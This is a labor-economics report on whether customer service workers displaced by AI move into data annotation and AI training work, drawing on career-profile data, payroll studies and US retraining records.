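# Do displaced service workers move into AI training and data work?

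## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Call center workers answer customers' calls, chats and emails, either for the company that sells the product or for an outside firm it hires. These outside firms make up the business process outsourcing (BPO) industry, which also does back-office work for its clients. As AI chatbots take over part of what call centers do, outsourcing firms, consultants and some commentators have argued that the technology will also create work for the people it displaces, who can become "AI trainers" because AI systems need people to teach and check them. That job title covers both the person who draws boxes around cars in photographs and the doctor who grades a model's diagnosis. A more exact term for the whole field is data work, meaning human labor that produces, labels, checks or grades the data companies use to build and test AI systems.

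The boldest version comes from Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires experts to train AI models. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025, he described a "new job category of people training agents", or AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He expected it to spread across banking, consulting, software engineering and customer support. In his account, a support worker would find mistakes the agent makes and turn them into scored practice exercises instead of answering the same tickets every day. After training on an exercise, the agent could solve that problem whenever it came up. Foody thinks the worker needs no technical knowledge of AI, only the ability to spot the model's mistakes, so experience in customer support could be enough to qualify.

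Other versions of the claim are weaker. The World Economic Forum (2019) presented data labeling as an opportunity for low-skilled workers and people in developing countries, citing a nonprofit that trains Syrian refugees in Jordan to do it. Fusion CX's *The New Call Center Workforce*, a recruiting page from an outsourcing company, lists AI trainers and data annotators as members of today's call center teams. The consultancy Avasant has made a similar forecast for the Philippines. Sama, a vendor (a company that supplies data work to AI developers), says people who now label data will move up to correcting what models produce. In February 2026, a column in Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, called professional AI training the "one clear example" of new work that AI has led to, but it also raised the question of whether such careers will last.

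In *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, Shapero (2026), LinkedIn's chief operating officer, named data annotators among the new roles, alongside AI engineers and "forward-deployed" engineers, who work inside a customer's business. LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) uses the more guarded phrase "AI-related job opportunities". Neither text breaks the 1.3 million down by role, so annotators could account for most of it or very little. LinkedIn also wrote that these roles did not exist five years ago, which is wrong for annotators, since the World Economic Forum was recommending the work in 2019. LinkedIn's separate ranking of fast-growing jobs also includes data annotators, but it doesn't show their hours or pay, because LinkedIn compiles it from the job titles that members put on their profiles, as Social Media Today explains.

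### The economic idea, and what it leaves open

The claim has a theoretical basis in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which treats production as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, and this "displacement effect" lowers labor's share of income. New tasks in which people have a comparative advantage create an opposing "reinstatement effect", which in the model always raises both the demand for labor and labor's share. Data work seems to fit this description. The chatbot takes over the task of answering, and people take on the new task of judging the answers, which they do better for now.

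Even within the theory, reinstatement need not keep pace with displacement. When Acemoglu and Restrepo broke down industry-level data, they attributed the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. More important here, the "labor" that new tasks reinstate is labor in total, not necessarily the workers who were displaced. If a firm drops a thousand support agents in Manila while a vendor hires a thousand law graduates in Chicago to grade legal drafts, total employment is unchanged even though none of the agents has a new job.

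New kinds of work go somewhat more often to young and highly educated workers. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, matched the job descriptions that Americans wrote on census forms against lists of newly recognized job titles. In 2011–2023, 18.3% of workers held jobs with titles that had emerged since 1970. Within the same detailed occupation, industry and county, people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to hold one. Workers under 30 were the most likely of any age group, and those aged 55 to 64 the least. The change in where new work appears may matter more than these differences. In 1950 more than four in ten workers with new titles were in production or clerical jobs, roughly the middle of the pay scale. Recently more than four in ten have been in professional and managerial jobs, at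 the top of the scale. A displaced clerical worker therefore has to move further up the scale to reach much of the new work than one displaced in 1950 did. The title list stops at 2018, so it provides no direct evidence about AI trainers.

The computer era offers a closer precedent. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) found that older workers struggled to move into jobs that made heavy use of information technology, so the economy adjusted partly as younger generations gradually filled those jobs. When Fortune (2025) asked Foody about the ethics of training AI to replace jobs, he granted that productivity gains cause "short-term job losses" but said every major technical revolution had eventually made life better. Both statements could be true and the people who lose their jobs could still be worse off. A 2026 review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, found the evidence on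 AI's present effects on the labor market inconclusive and listed the transition between jobs among the subjects that need far more research.

### What data workers do

The oldest kind of data work is annotation, the labeling of existing material. A worker draws a rectangle, or "bounding box", around each pedestrian in a street photograph, marks the topic of a message or transcribes a recording. Increasingly, a model generates the label and the worker confirms or corrects it. Unclear cases require judgment. Sama gives the example of a blurry shape that could fit either a small box or a much longer one, where a good annotator supplies both and explains why.

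Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes two answers to the same question and a rater (a data worker who scores or compares outputs) picks the better one. With many of these choices, the developer can train the model toward the kind of answer people prefer. The method suits qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as tone. It needs a human choice for every pair.

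A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. Foody compares it to the marking scheme a professor draws up for an essay. A rubric for a refund request, for example, might award two points for checking the order date and one for stating the deadline, and deduct five for promising money that company policy does not allow. The model attempts the task many times, another model often scores the attempts, and training favors those that scored well. Rubrics need less human work because a person writes one once and it can be used to grade any number of attempts, which is why Foody considers this kind of data the most valuable.

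Testing uses the same tools to measure a model. For one of its tests, Mercor surveyed hundreds of experts in each industry about how they divide their working time, then had them write questions and rubrics to match. Testing also includes searching for errors, the work Foody has in mind for the support worker. The resulting practice exercises are called "reinforcement learning environments", simulated settings in which an agent tries a task and receives a score.

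Whether a call center worker could do this work depends on the type of task. Basic annotation requires care and a few hours' instruction. Rubric work requires knowing what a good answer looks like, which a good support agent does know for customer support questions. An interviewee in BusinessWorld, a Philippine newspaper, was less hopeful than Foody, saying that outsourcing workers in the Philippines have trained in voice and empathy, which leaves a large gap between them and people able to annotate data or train bots. Vendors have also been shifting from generalists, who need no particular degree, to specialists hired for their degrees.

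### From developer to vendor to worker

AI developers seldom hire these people themselves. In Foody's example, a laboratory that wants its model to write better poems goes to Mercor, which finds poets, screens them through video interviews conducted by an AI, and pays them by the hour as contractors under confidentiality agreements. The poets write example answers and rubrics. Mercor checks the work, partly with AI models that flag people who are tired or not trying, and passes the results to the laboratory. The project ends when the laboratory has what it needs.

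In another arrangement, Sama works in Africa as a subcontractor that finds and manages annotation workers for large technology firms, according to The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty nonprofit. Crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk are a looser arrangement. *Digital Labor* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025), a review of 143 studies, defines them as intermediaries that often assign and evaluate tasks automatically and minimize direct contact between client and worker. In every arrangement the developer buys a quantity of work, and the vendor largely decides how many people share it, on what terms and in which country. In October 2025 Mercor had just over 300 full-time employees and, by Foody's account, tens of thousands of people working on its platform at any given time.

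### Five tests

The claim holds only if there are enough data jobs, displaced service workers get them, weekly pay is about the same as in their old jobs, the work lasts, and it is available where they live. Some of these conditions may hold even if others don't.

The number of jobs looks like the easiest test of the claim, but Foody's own economic argument makes that test hard to pass. He compares training agents to writing software, a fixed cost that a company pays once and spreads over unlimited use, so twice as many customer calls do not require twice as many trainers. He also thinks cheaper software will create demand for far more software, but allows that the world may need only so much customer support.

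Testing whether the same people move from service jobs into AI training and data work requires records that follow individuals over time. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, for example, uses a US government survey of about 9,000 people born between 1980 and 1984, which records their jobs week by week and their reasons for leaving. Those reasons distinguish displaced workers, whose employers cut their jobs, from workers who quit for something better. People who were never hired do not count as displaced.

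Pay needs to be compared by the week, since hourly rates mislead when paid hours differ. Hourly rates vary widely among AI trainers. In data from Deel, a payroll company, 30.3% earn $15 to $20 an hour, 19.1% earn $50 to $75, and 6.1% earn $100 or more. But a rater who gets twelve paid hours at $20 earns $240 for the week, less than half of the $600 a call center worker earns from forty hours at $15. Rahman and Sultana found that workers paid by the task are commonly not paid for time spent waiting for tasks or learning the tools.

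Duration means how long a person can expect the work to last, which may be the length of one project. As for place, Deel finds 58% of AI trainers in the United States, 7.2% in India, 4.6% in the Philippines and 1.7% in Kenya. These shares come from Deel's own data and combine all kinds of trainers, so they are a rough guide at best. But an industry distributed this way would replace few lost jobs in Manila even if it replaced many in Texas.

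### Conversion rate and source share

Much of the evidence on the second test comes from surveys that ask data workers what they did before. Suppose a quarter of them came from customer service. It is tempting to conclude that data work is absorbing customer service workers, and the conclusion does not follow. The quarter is a source share, the proportion of new data workers who came from service jobs. The claim concerns the conversion rate, the proportion of displaced service workers who take up data work. With c for the conversion rate, s for the source share, N for the number of new data jobs and D for the number of displaced workers, the two are related by

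c = s × N / D

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 service workers are displaced, 10,000 data jobs are created, and the source share is 25%. Former service workers then fill 2,500 of the data jobs, which is a conversion rate of 2.5%. The other 97,500 find other work or none. With the same source share, a conversion rate of 50% would require 200,000 new data jobs, two for every job lost.

A low source share can also be misleading, because the conversion rate may still be high. If only 1,000 people had lost their jobs, a source share of 5% among 10,000 data workers would mean that 500 of the displaced workers, or half, had moved into data work. The conversion rate also cannot exceed N / D, whatever training programs are offered. With 10,000 jobs for 100,000 displaced workers, it cannot pass 10% even if vendors hire only displaced workers.

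In practice the formula tends to overestimate how many displaced service workers move into data work. Surveys of data workers usually record a past service job but not whether an employer cut it, so s includes people who left by choice. N and D must also cover the same place and period, or the ratio means little.

### Why worker counts do not add up

Nobody knows the remaining quantity, N. Vendors publish headcounts, but some count everyone who ever registered and others count only active workers, where "active" can mean having bid for a task or having been paid for one. Few publish the full-time equivalent, the number of full-time jobs that the total paid hours would fill, which is needed for a comparison with lost jobs. Adding the vendors' figures also counts some people more than once, since many sign up with several vendors.

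The World Bank ran into all of these problems when it tried to count online gig workers, a much wider group that includes freelance designers and programmers. Datta, Chen and colleagues (2023) used two methods in *Working Without Borders*. They first collected registration figures from platforms' websites and filled the gaps with a statistical model. They then corrected for overlap, since their surveys showed that the average worker had registered on 1.83 platforms and that 1.19 people worked from each account. This gave 154 million registered workers. To estimate how many were active, they took each platform's monthly web visitors, removed those who left at once, and assumed that about three quarters of the rest were workers and not clients. They compared the result with the registrations and estimated 52 million active workers, although the conclusion of the same chapter gives 60 million.

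Datta and colleagues' second method was an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries, which they scaled up to the world. They estimated that there were as many as 435 million online gig workers. Of these, 132.5 million were "main" workers, who either worked more than 20 hours a week and earned at least a quarter of their income this way, or worked 10 to 20 hours and earned more than half. In the Philippines, their estimate of main workers was within 6% of labor force data, but their estimate including occasional workers was more than four times what those data implied. The figures for main workers are therefore fairly solid, while the large totals depend on who counts as a worker.

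These estimates date from 2022 and 2023, before much of the current demand for AI training, and they exclude annotators employed in vendors' offices, so they can't be used as a count of data workers. The method does show how much accurate figures for the same workforce can differ. A vendor with 100,000 registered workers, of whom 37% are active (the average across the World Bank's platforms), has 37,000 active workers. Assuming for illustration that each gets ten paid hours a week, their work would fill 9,250 full-time jobs. The same correction applies to the conversion rate. If the 10,000 data workers in the earlier example also averaged ten paid hours, the 2,500 former service workers among them would hold the equivalent of 625 full-time jobs, compared with 100,000 lost.

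## Where call center workers go when they leave

Few researchers have tracked call center workers from job to job across countries. The broadest attempt is *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, a workforce data supplier. Revelio Labs collects career histories from online professional profiles. If a profile lists a call center job until 2024 and a sales job after that, the company counts that person as leaving call centers and entering sales.

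Some workers are much more likely than others to have a profile, so Revelio Labs weights the profiles it finds. In an example from its *Methodologies*, a quarter of German nurses have profiles, so each nurse with a profile counts as four. Detailed figures by occupation are available only for the United States. For other countries, the company multiplies a rate for the occupation by a rate for the country, which assumes that the two are independent. This assumption is doubtful for call centers. Agents in a poorer country who serve foreign customers in English probably have profiles more often than other office workers there, in which case Revelio Labs overcounts them. If the error stays constant over time, it distorts the estimated size of the workforce more than the trend.

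### The decline in headcount

By Revelio Labs' measure, the world's call centers employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Headcount was lower than a year earlier at the end of each of the eight most recent quarters. Those are the only year-over-year falls in 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the latest is the steepest.

The decline started in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to track other office and administrative work. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, it stalled or shrank while other white-collar employment kept growing, so a general slump in office work can't explain the decline. But comparing trends doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes specific to customer service, such as companies cutting back after heavy hiring during the pandemic. Not every country is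 losing jobs. Philippine outsourcing, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

The losses so far are modest, but call center operators are planning for more automation. TP, one of the largest, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts.

### Destinations and pay

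Revelio Labs tracked workers who left call centers in middle-income countries, where these jobs have long been one of the more reliable ways into formal office work. Half of those who move go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% go into technical support, software and data, or customer success (helping business clients make full use of a product they have bought). Median pay in those jobs is 7% to 13% higher. The other two fifths or so go into other kinds of work.

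The better-paid fields are still growing in the same countries, so shrinking demand cannot explain why so few people enter them. Employers may want qualifications that call center workers lack. That would matter for data work too, because vendors are increasingly hiring specialists.

The pay figures are less certain than the job changes. Revelio Labs predicts each salary rather than observing it, using a model based on job title, seniority, location, company and tenure. It trains the model on visa applications, job postings and self-reported salaries, then adjusts the predictions for country. A 7% rise means that the new kind of job typically pays 7% more than the old kind. It does not reflect how many hours a particular person gets, which is the main uncertainty in contract data work.

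### Where data work would appear

Revelio Labs does not name data work among the destinations in its main findings. Perhaps hardly any call center workers move into it, or the company counts data workers in a broader category. It groups job titles by how similar their activities are, merging about 17,000 roles step by step into as few as 10 categories. A data annotator could plausibly fall into either of two groups, and which one matters a good deal for the claim.

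One possible category for annotators is software and data, which is part of the better-paid 10.8%. The US Labor Department's Office of Apprenticeship made a similar choice in *New Apprenticeable Occupation* (2025), where it listed "AI Data Annotator" among the computer occupations, under the code for information security analysts. If Revelio Labs classifies annotators the same way, they can only be a small share of those who move, because the 10.8% also includes technical support and customer success.

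Annotators may instead be counted as office workers. *The Unsung Heroes Fueling the AI Revolution* (2023), a Revelio Labs article about freelancers, treated data entry and data labeling as a single skill. Annotators would then be among the half of departing workers who take other office, sales or customer service jobs, and there could be considerably more of them. The published percentages don't show which possibility is right.

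*AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026), a second study by Revelio Labs, examines the backgrounds of AI engineers and of AI project coordinators, who manage the introduction of AI systems. The most common backgrounds were academic research and data analysis, followed closely by manufacturing engineering. Consulting and marketing were less common, and the study does not list customer service. Neither role is data work, and both need more technical training than annotation does, so this is only indirect evidence.

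The same study has some evidence on whether employers will move their own support staff into AI jobs. Only about 18% of career changes into the two AI roles happened within the same company, compared with 28% of career changes overall.

### What online profiles miss

The most serious gap for data work is gig work. Revelio Labs includes temporary and contract staff in its headcounts, according to its *FAQs*, but it only captures jobs that people list. Someone who labels images for a few hours in the evening has little reason to add this work to a professional profile, and a confidentiality agreement may discourage them from doing so.

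Data based on the occupation workers report could leave out most annotators. The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) describes a report that the consultancy Oxford Economics prepared for Scale AI, a large annotation vendor. Oxford Economics counted nearly 200,000 people with earnings from annotation, and only 9,000 additional full-time jobs. Workers in those full-time jobs are far more likely to name annotation as their occupation.

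Weighting can correct for the number of people without any profile, but it can't recover their careers. When Revelio Labs counts one nurse with a profile as four, it in effect assumes that the other three had the same career. Call center workers who keep a profile up to date are probably the ones hoping for another office job. Those who went on to drive a taxi or work in a family shop have less use for one.

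The percentages cover only people who move to a new job, because those who stop working have no next job to list. If 100 people leave call centers and 60 of them list a new job, the 10.8% who reach the better-paid fields are six or seven of the original 100. Revelio Labs also notes that people are slow to update their profiles after changing jobs, especially if they were laid off. For recent months, it uses a model to predict the missing arrivals and departures. The data are therefore least reliable for recently displaced workers.

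Leaving out gig work makes data work look like a rarer destination than it is, and leaving out people who are out of work makes the outcomes look better than they are. Profiles also rarely give the reason for leaving a job, so the people Revelio Labs counts as movers include both displaced workers and people who resigned for a better offer.

### American call center careers before chatbots

*Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* avoids some of these problems by using the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, in which interviewers ask the same Americans about all their jobs, including those they might not list online. The career histories end in 2022, when the respondents were 38 to 42, so they show what happened to call center workers before AI chatbots could have had much effect.

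The median time in a call center job was less than a year, and only about a quarter of workers came back for a second stint. Around 8% of the sample worked in a call center at some point, about five times the 1.3% to 1.7% who were doing so at any given time. This high turnover explains how the industry can employ millions of people even though few make a career of it.

About half of the next jobs were in sales or in a mixed category of white-collar work. This is close to Revelio Labs' finding for middle-income countries, where half of movers go to customer service, sales or office jobs, although the categories differ somewhat. Call center workers were already making these moves before chatbots arrived, so the moves alone are not a sign that AI displaced anyone. It is unclear whether sales and office jobs can still take in as many people, since AI can do part of that work too.

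The post presents the short stints as good news, because for most people the job was only a stop on the way to something else. That view is reasonable for workers who chose when to leave, but a worker whose employer cuts the job has to start looking immediately, possibly in competition with many colleagues who have the same experience. The analysis combines the next jobs of all leavers, so it doesn't show whether displaced workers did worse. It also can't show how many would take up data work today, because most of these careers predate the current demand for AI training.

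### Fewer young workers in rich countries

Because the decline began in high-income countries, displaced workers should be easiest to find there. The best recent evidence for the United States is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analyzed ADP payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. The paper found no evidence of widespread job displacement. Employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

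Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay changed little.

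In the first version of the study, from August 2025, which charts customer service separately, employment of the youngest customer service workers fell after late 2022 while employment of older groups continued to grow. Experienced workers, whom Foody has in mind to train AI agents, thus appear to be safer than beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they control for the education levels of occupations, some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference than the ADP data. Their main sample includes only firms that ADP observed throughout the period, so a call center that closed would drop out. The sample is also limited to full-time employees, so it would not include a young person who turned to contract data work.

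Some of the jobs lost in rich countries may also have moved abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor more easily across borders when AI reduces language barriers. Offshoring displaces American agents but doesn't eliminate their jobs, so it cannot explain the fall in the global total.

The clearest corporate example is Salesforce, the business software company, which cut 4,000 customer support roles and kept about 5,000, according to Fortune. When the cut became public in September 2025, the company said its AI agents had reduced support cases and it no longer actively refilled support engineer positions. It said it had moved "hundreds" of employees into professional services, sales and customer success. If that means fewer than a thousand, it accounts for less than a quarter of the roles cut. Salesforce did not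 say what happened to the rest, and it did not mention moving anyone into data work.

A year later, Salesforce made a similar forecast for other employers. It expects AI to take over repetitive tasks in Philippine outsourcing and leave employees with more complex, higher-value ones (Calimag, 2026, *Salesforce says AI will reshape PH BPO jobs*). Salesforce sells software that would do the repetitive tasks, so it has an interest in this forecast.

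### Why there are few displaced workers to follow

Salesforce's decision not to refill positions illustrates the main difficulty in testing the claim, which is that an employer with high turnover can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts annual turnover in American contact centers at 30% to 45% and estimates that employers have to fill more than 750,000 positions a year to replace people who leave. The same article reports that the number of customer service representatives in the United States fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000. That loss of 106,000 jobs equals about seven weeks of replacement hiring.

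Official projections follow the same pattern. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035, or roughly 14,000 jobs a year. It also expects about 289,500 openings a year, all of them to replace people who change occupation or stop working. Employers could produce the whole decline by leaving one in twenty departing workers unreplaced. The consultancy WDGC, writing in Contact Center Pipeline, thinks the decline may be closer to 10%, and even that would require few layoffs.

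Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap for young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. The same seems to be true of white-collar work more widely. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, who produced the estimate, attribute the shortfall to people whom companies never hired and name AI as a possible cause.

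Outsourcing makes job losses even harder to trace, because a client can buy less work from an outside firm without laying off any of its own employees. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, gives the example of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where outsourced jobs disappeared without a formal layoff process. The people who did that work may have moved to another client's account, resigned or lost their jobs, and the bank's staff records would not show which.

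The conversion rate, the share of displaced service workers who take up data work, can therefore overstate how much data work makes up for lost jobs. If an industry cuts 100,000 jobs but lays off only 5,000 people, and 500 of those become annotators, the conversion rate is 10%. But the 500 annotation jobs replace only 0.5% of the lost jobs, and less if the work is part-time.

Much of the loss then falls on people who would have been hired and were not. A 22-year-old looking for call center work in 2026 may find no opening, though she would have found one in 2023. She does not count as displaced, and she would not qualify for a retraining program that requires a layoff. If she signs up with an annotation vendor instead, her profile shows data work as her first job, and Revelio Labs records no move out of customer service.

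## What US retraining records show

Americans who lose a job can use a public retraining system, and a planned move from customer service into AI work would probably go through it. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), a 2014 federal law, pays for job training and job-search help, which people apply for at local American Job Centers. One training program serves "dislocated workers", meaning people whose employer laid them off, gave them notice or closed the plant. Another gives priority to adults on low incomes or public assistance and does not require a layoff. Job-search help is widely available, but a caseworker has to assess people before WIOA pays for their training.

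About 500,000 people a year enter the two training programs, but only about 200,000 of them receive a training voucher, at a total cost of about $500 million. They can choose from more than 75,000 courses, from nursing degrees to data analysis with Microsoft Office, but have little information for comparing the courses' results.

State agencies file a record for each period a person spends in the program, including their earnings in the quarters before and after. The earnings data come from the wage reports that employers submit for unemployment insurance, so they don't depend on anyone updating an online profile. Two research teams have used these records to study whether retraining helps people whose jobs might be automated, and their findings seem to contradict each other.

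### What trainees earned

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, compared people who received training with people who received only job-search help. They paired each trainee with a job seeker who left the program in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group, with similar exposure to AI. They also looked for a close match on age, sex, education, location and several other traits. They estimated the value of training from the difference in later earnings within each pair.

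The exposure score, developed in 2017, rates how suitable an occupation's tasks are for machine learning. Occupations above the median count as highly exposed. Customer service representatives were the largest group of trainees in the most exposed fifth, followed by cashiers and office clerks.

In the August 2025 version of the paper, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, in 2010 dollars. That is roughly $113 a week, or 14% of their previous earnings. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained $1,945. People who aimed for an AI-intensive occupation gained $1,039, which is 29% less than $1,470. Hyman and colleagues describe this difference as a penalty.

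The 29% figure comes from an odd comparison, because the trainees who aimed for AI-intensive work came from all kinds of occupations, not only exposed ones. Compared with trainees who aimed for less exposed work, who gained $2,272, the penalty is 54%. Some of that gap may exist because people aiming for AI-intensive work had been earning about $2,200 more per quarter before training, so they had less room to improve.

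The gains also don't account for time spent in training. Trainees from exposed occupations spent about five quarters in the program, and their matches spent about three. In the worst case, a trainee gives up almost two quarters of pay at the old wage, roughly $20,800, and needs about three and a half years of $1,470 quarterly gains to recover it. The true cost is probably lower, since 30% of these trainees had a job when they enrolled.

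Hyman and colleagues have since revised the paper, using data that run to 2024 and cover 1.9 million training spells instead of 1.6 million. They no longer summarize the results with a single average, but they report that the return for trainees from highly exposed occupations rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and less to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI. The revised abstract drops the 29% penalty, so that number is best read as an early estimate. In both versions, trainees did better by moving away from AI-exposed work than by moving further into it.

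The rise over time is a reason for caution. In the earlier version, Hyman and colleagues found that the gains came mostly from the years with the worst labor shortages. They suggest that a training certificate helps more when firms have to hire people they would normally pass over. If AI displaced many service workers at once, employers would have more applicants to choose from, and the same certificate might help much less.

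### Where customer service trainees went

Former customer service representatives mostly did not end up in AI-related work. Hyman and colleagues found them taking physical jobs such as truck driving and moving, which are less exposed to AI.

The researchers built an "AI Retrainability Index" to see which workers could profitably move toward AI. An occupation scores high when people leaving it both move into more AI-exposed jobs and earn more than their matches do. Only three of 23 broad occupational groups had a positive score: legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts and media. Office and administrative support, in which customer service representatives are the largest group of trainees, came 22nd. A paralegal could move to another exposed desk job, such as insurance claims clerk, and be better off, but a call center worker usually could not.

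The paper's more hopeful headline, that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", is therefore weak evidence about call centers. For occupations that were already highly exposed to AI, the share was 21% to 23%. That share is measured relative to matched job seekers, so workers can count as retrainable even if they moved away from exposed work, as long as their matches moved further away. Without that adjustment, the share was 9% to 11%. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, co-author Karen Ni also warned against generalizing, because the trainees were mostly lower-income people who could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as a regional office closing.

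Truck driving and nursing require a license, which people get through training. Hyman and colleagues point to nursing assistants who became registered nurses, whose pay rose while their exposure to AI stayed the same. Basic annotation takes a few hours to learn and requires no license, so a publicly funded course would not limit competition for jobs the way a licensing requirement does.

### The case against retraining

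In May 2026, Google DeepMind published a less encouraging study of the same program. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined more than 23 million completed spells from 2017 to 2023. It included everyone who got substantial help, and only about 5% received any training.

Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's outcome from −1 to 1, where zero means no change. Half of the score is the change in wages. The other half is the change in how routine the work is, split equally between mental and manual tasks, because computers and machines took over routine work in earlier decades. The median score was 0.01. About 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Wages accounted for most of the good outcomes, and people rarely moved into less routine work. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that the program works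 as a second chance for people in difficulty and does not protect them against automation.

Only about 1.2% of the 23 million records have occupation codes for both the old and the new job, so the finding about returning to the same occupation comes from a small part of the data. Those codes probably come from better-run districts, where results may also be better. Jacobs and Canedy also had to leave out people with no earnings after the program, who are likely to have done worst. Both problems would make the program look better than it is, which strengthens their pessimistic conclusion.

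### How both studies can be right

Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams studied different people. In Jacobs and Canedy's results, the people who return to their old field are overwhelmingly people who received no training. Hyman and colleagues used people like them as the comparison group, and found that only a small share of trainees stayed in the same detailed occupation. Jacobs and Canedy's figures for trainees agree with this. Customer service was the most common job before training, at 4.2% of trainees, and fell to 3.2% afterwards, while truck driving became the most common, at 16.1%.

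The teams also define a good outcome differently. If a customer service representative becomes a truck driver on higher pay, Hyman and colleagues count both the extra earnings and the move to a job with a much lower AI exposure score. Jacobs and Canedy also count the earnings, but they ask whether the new job is less routine, and it may not be. By their formula, trainees on average ended up in slightly more routine manual work. Their text describes this as a small improvement, but the formula subtracts it from the score. Jacobs and Canedy chose not to use AI exposure, partly because it doesn't show whether AI will replace a worker or make her more productive. They acknowledge that a move into less routine work could increase a worker's AI exposure.

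The teams also differ in how they handle a quarter of low earnings. People tend to enter training after their earnings have dropped. Suppose a worker's quarterly earnings fall from $10,000 to $6,000 when her employer cuts her hours. She enrolls in training and later earns $10,000 again. A before-and-after comparison would show a gain of $4,000, even if the course taught her nothing. Jacobs and Canedy think much of the wage growth among trainees is this kind of recovery, since trainees entered the program earning about half as much as other participants.

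The matched comparison largely avoids this problem, because the job seeker matched to each trainee should recover as well. In Hyman and colleagues' data, trainees from exposed occupations earned nearly the same as their matches in the quarter before the program ($10,687 versus $10,813). Trainees and their matches could still differ in motivation, or in whatever led a caseworker to approve one and not the other. Jacobs and Canedy point out that older randomized trials, which don't have this weakness, found no statistically significant gains in employment or earnings from such programs.

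The trends over time also seem to conflict. Hyman and colleagues find the largest returns in 2022–2024, while the share of participants with a positive score in Jacobs and Canedy's data fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023. Both could be true if the matched job seekers who received no training did especially badly after 2021, since trainees would then be further ahead of them without being better off than before.

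When Jacobs and Canedy matched trainees with similar non-trainees, training lowered the score very slightly, by 0.009, while apprenticeships raised it by 0.038. They advise caution about both results because comparable non-trainees were so scarce that they had to use many of them more than once. The score is also a crude measure of pay because it compresses wages onto a scale between the lowest and the highest in the data. If the highest wage were 250 times the lowest, a 14% raise would add only about 0.012, which a small shift toward routine work could cancel out. The apprenticeship result is more encouraging for employers who want to move their own staff into new roles, but apprenticeships make up only about 1% of the training in these records.

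### The workers with the fewest options

Neither study covers people who never reach a job center. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) estimated how well workers could cope if they lost their jobs. They built an index of the characteristics that make it easier to change jobs, covering 356 occupations and 95.9% of the US workforce, and compared it with exposure to AI.

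Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million people, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations that are highly exposed and have little capacity to adapt, mostly clerical and administrative ones. Manning and Aguirre stress that exposure means a job's tasks may change, not that the job will disappear. The index describes occupations, so it doesn't show which clerks have savings or a useful second skill.

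These workers are more common in smaller metropolitan areas and college towns, and in the Mountain West and parts of the Midwest, according to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university. Such places often have fewer other employers. That is the best argument for offering these workers data work, since much of it is done online and a clerk in a small town could do it without moving. Local conditions also mattered for retraining. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the local board that ran the program was among the best predictors of a good outcome, ahead of age or education.

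### Why data work does not appear

None of these results measures how many people moved into data work. In Hyman and colleagues' study, an "AI-intensive" occupation is one whose tasks a machine could plausibly do. That includes cashier jobs and the customer service jobs that displaced workers have just left. The lower return for people who aimed for such jobs is a reason for caution about moving from one exposed desk job to another, but it doesn't show what an annotator or expert grader earns. The study uses a 2010 list of occupations, which has no entry for AI trainers.

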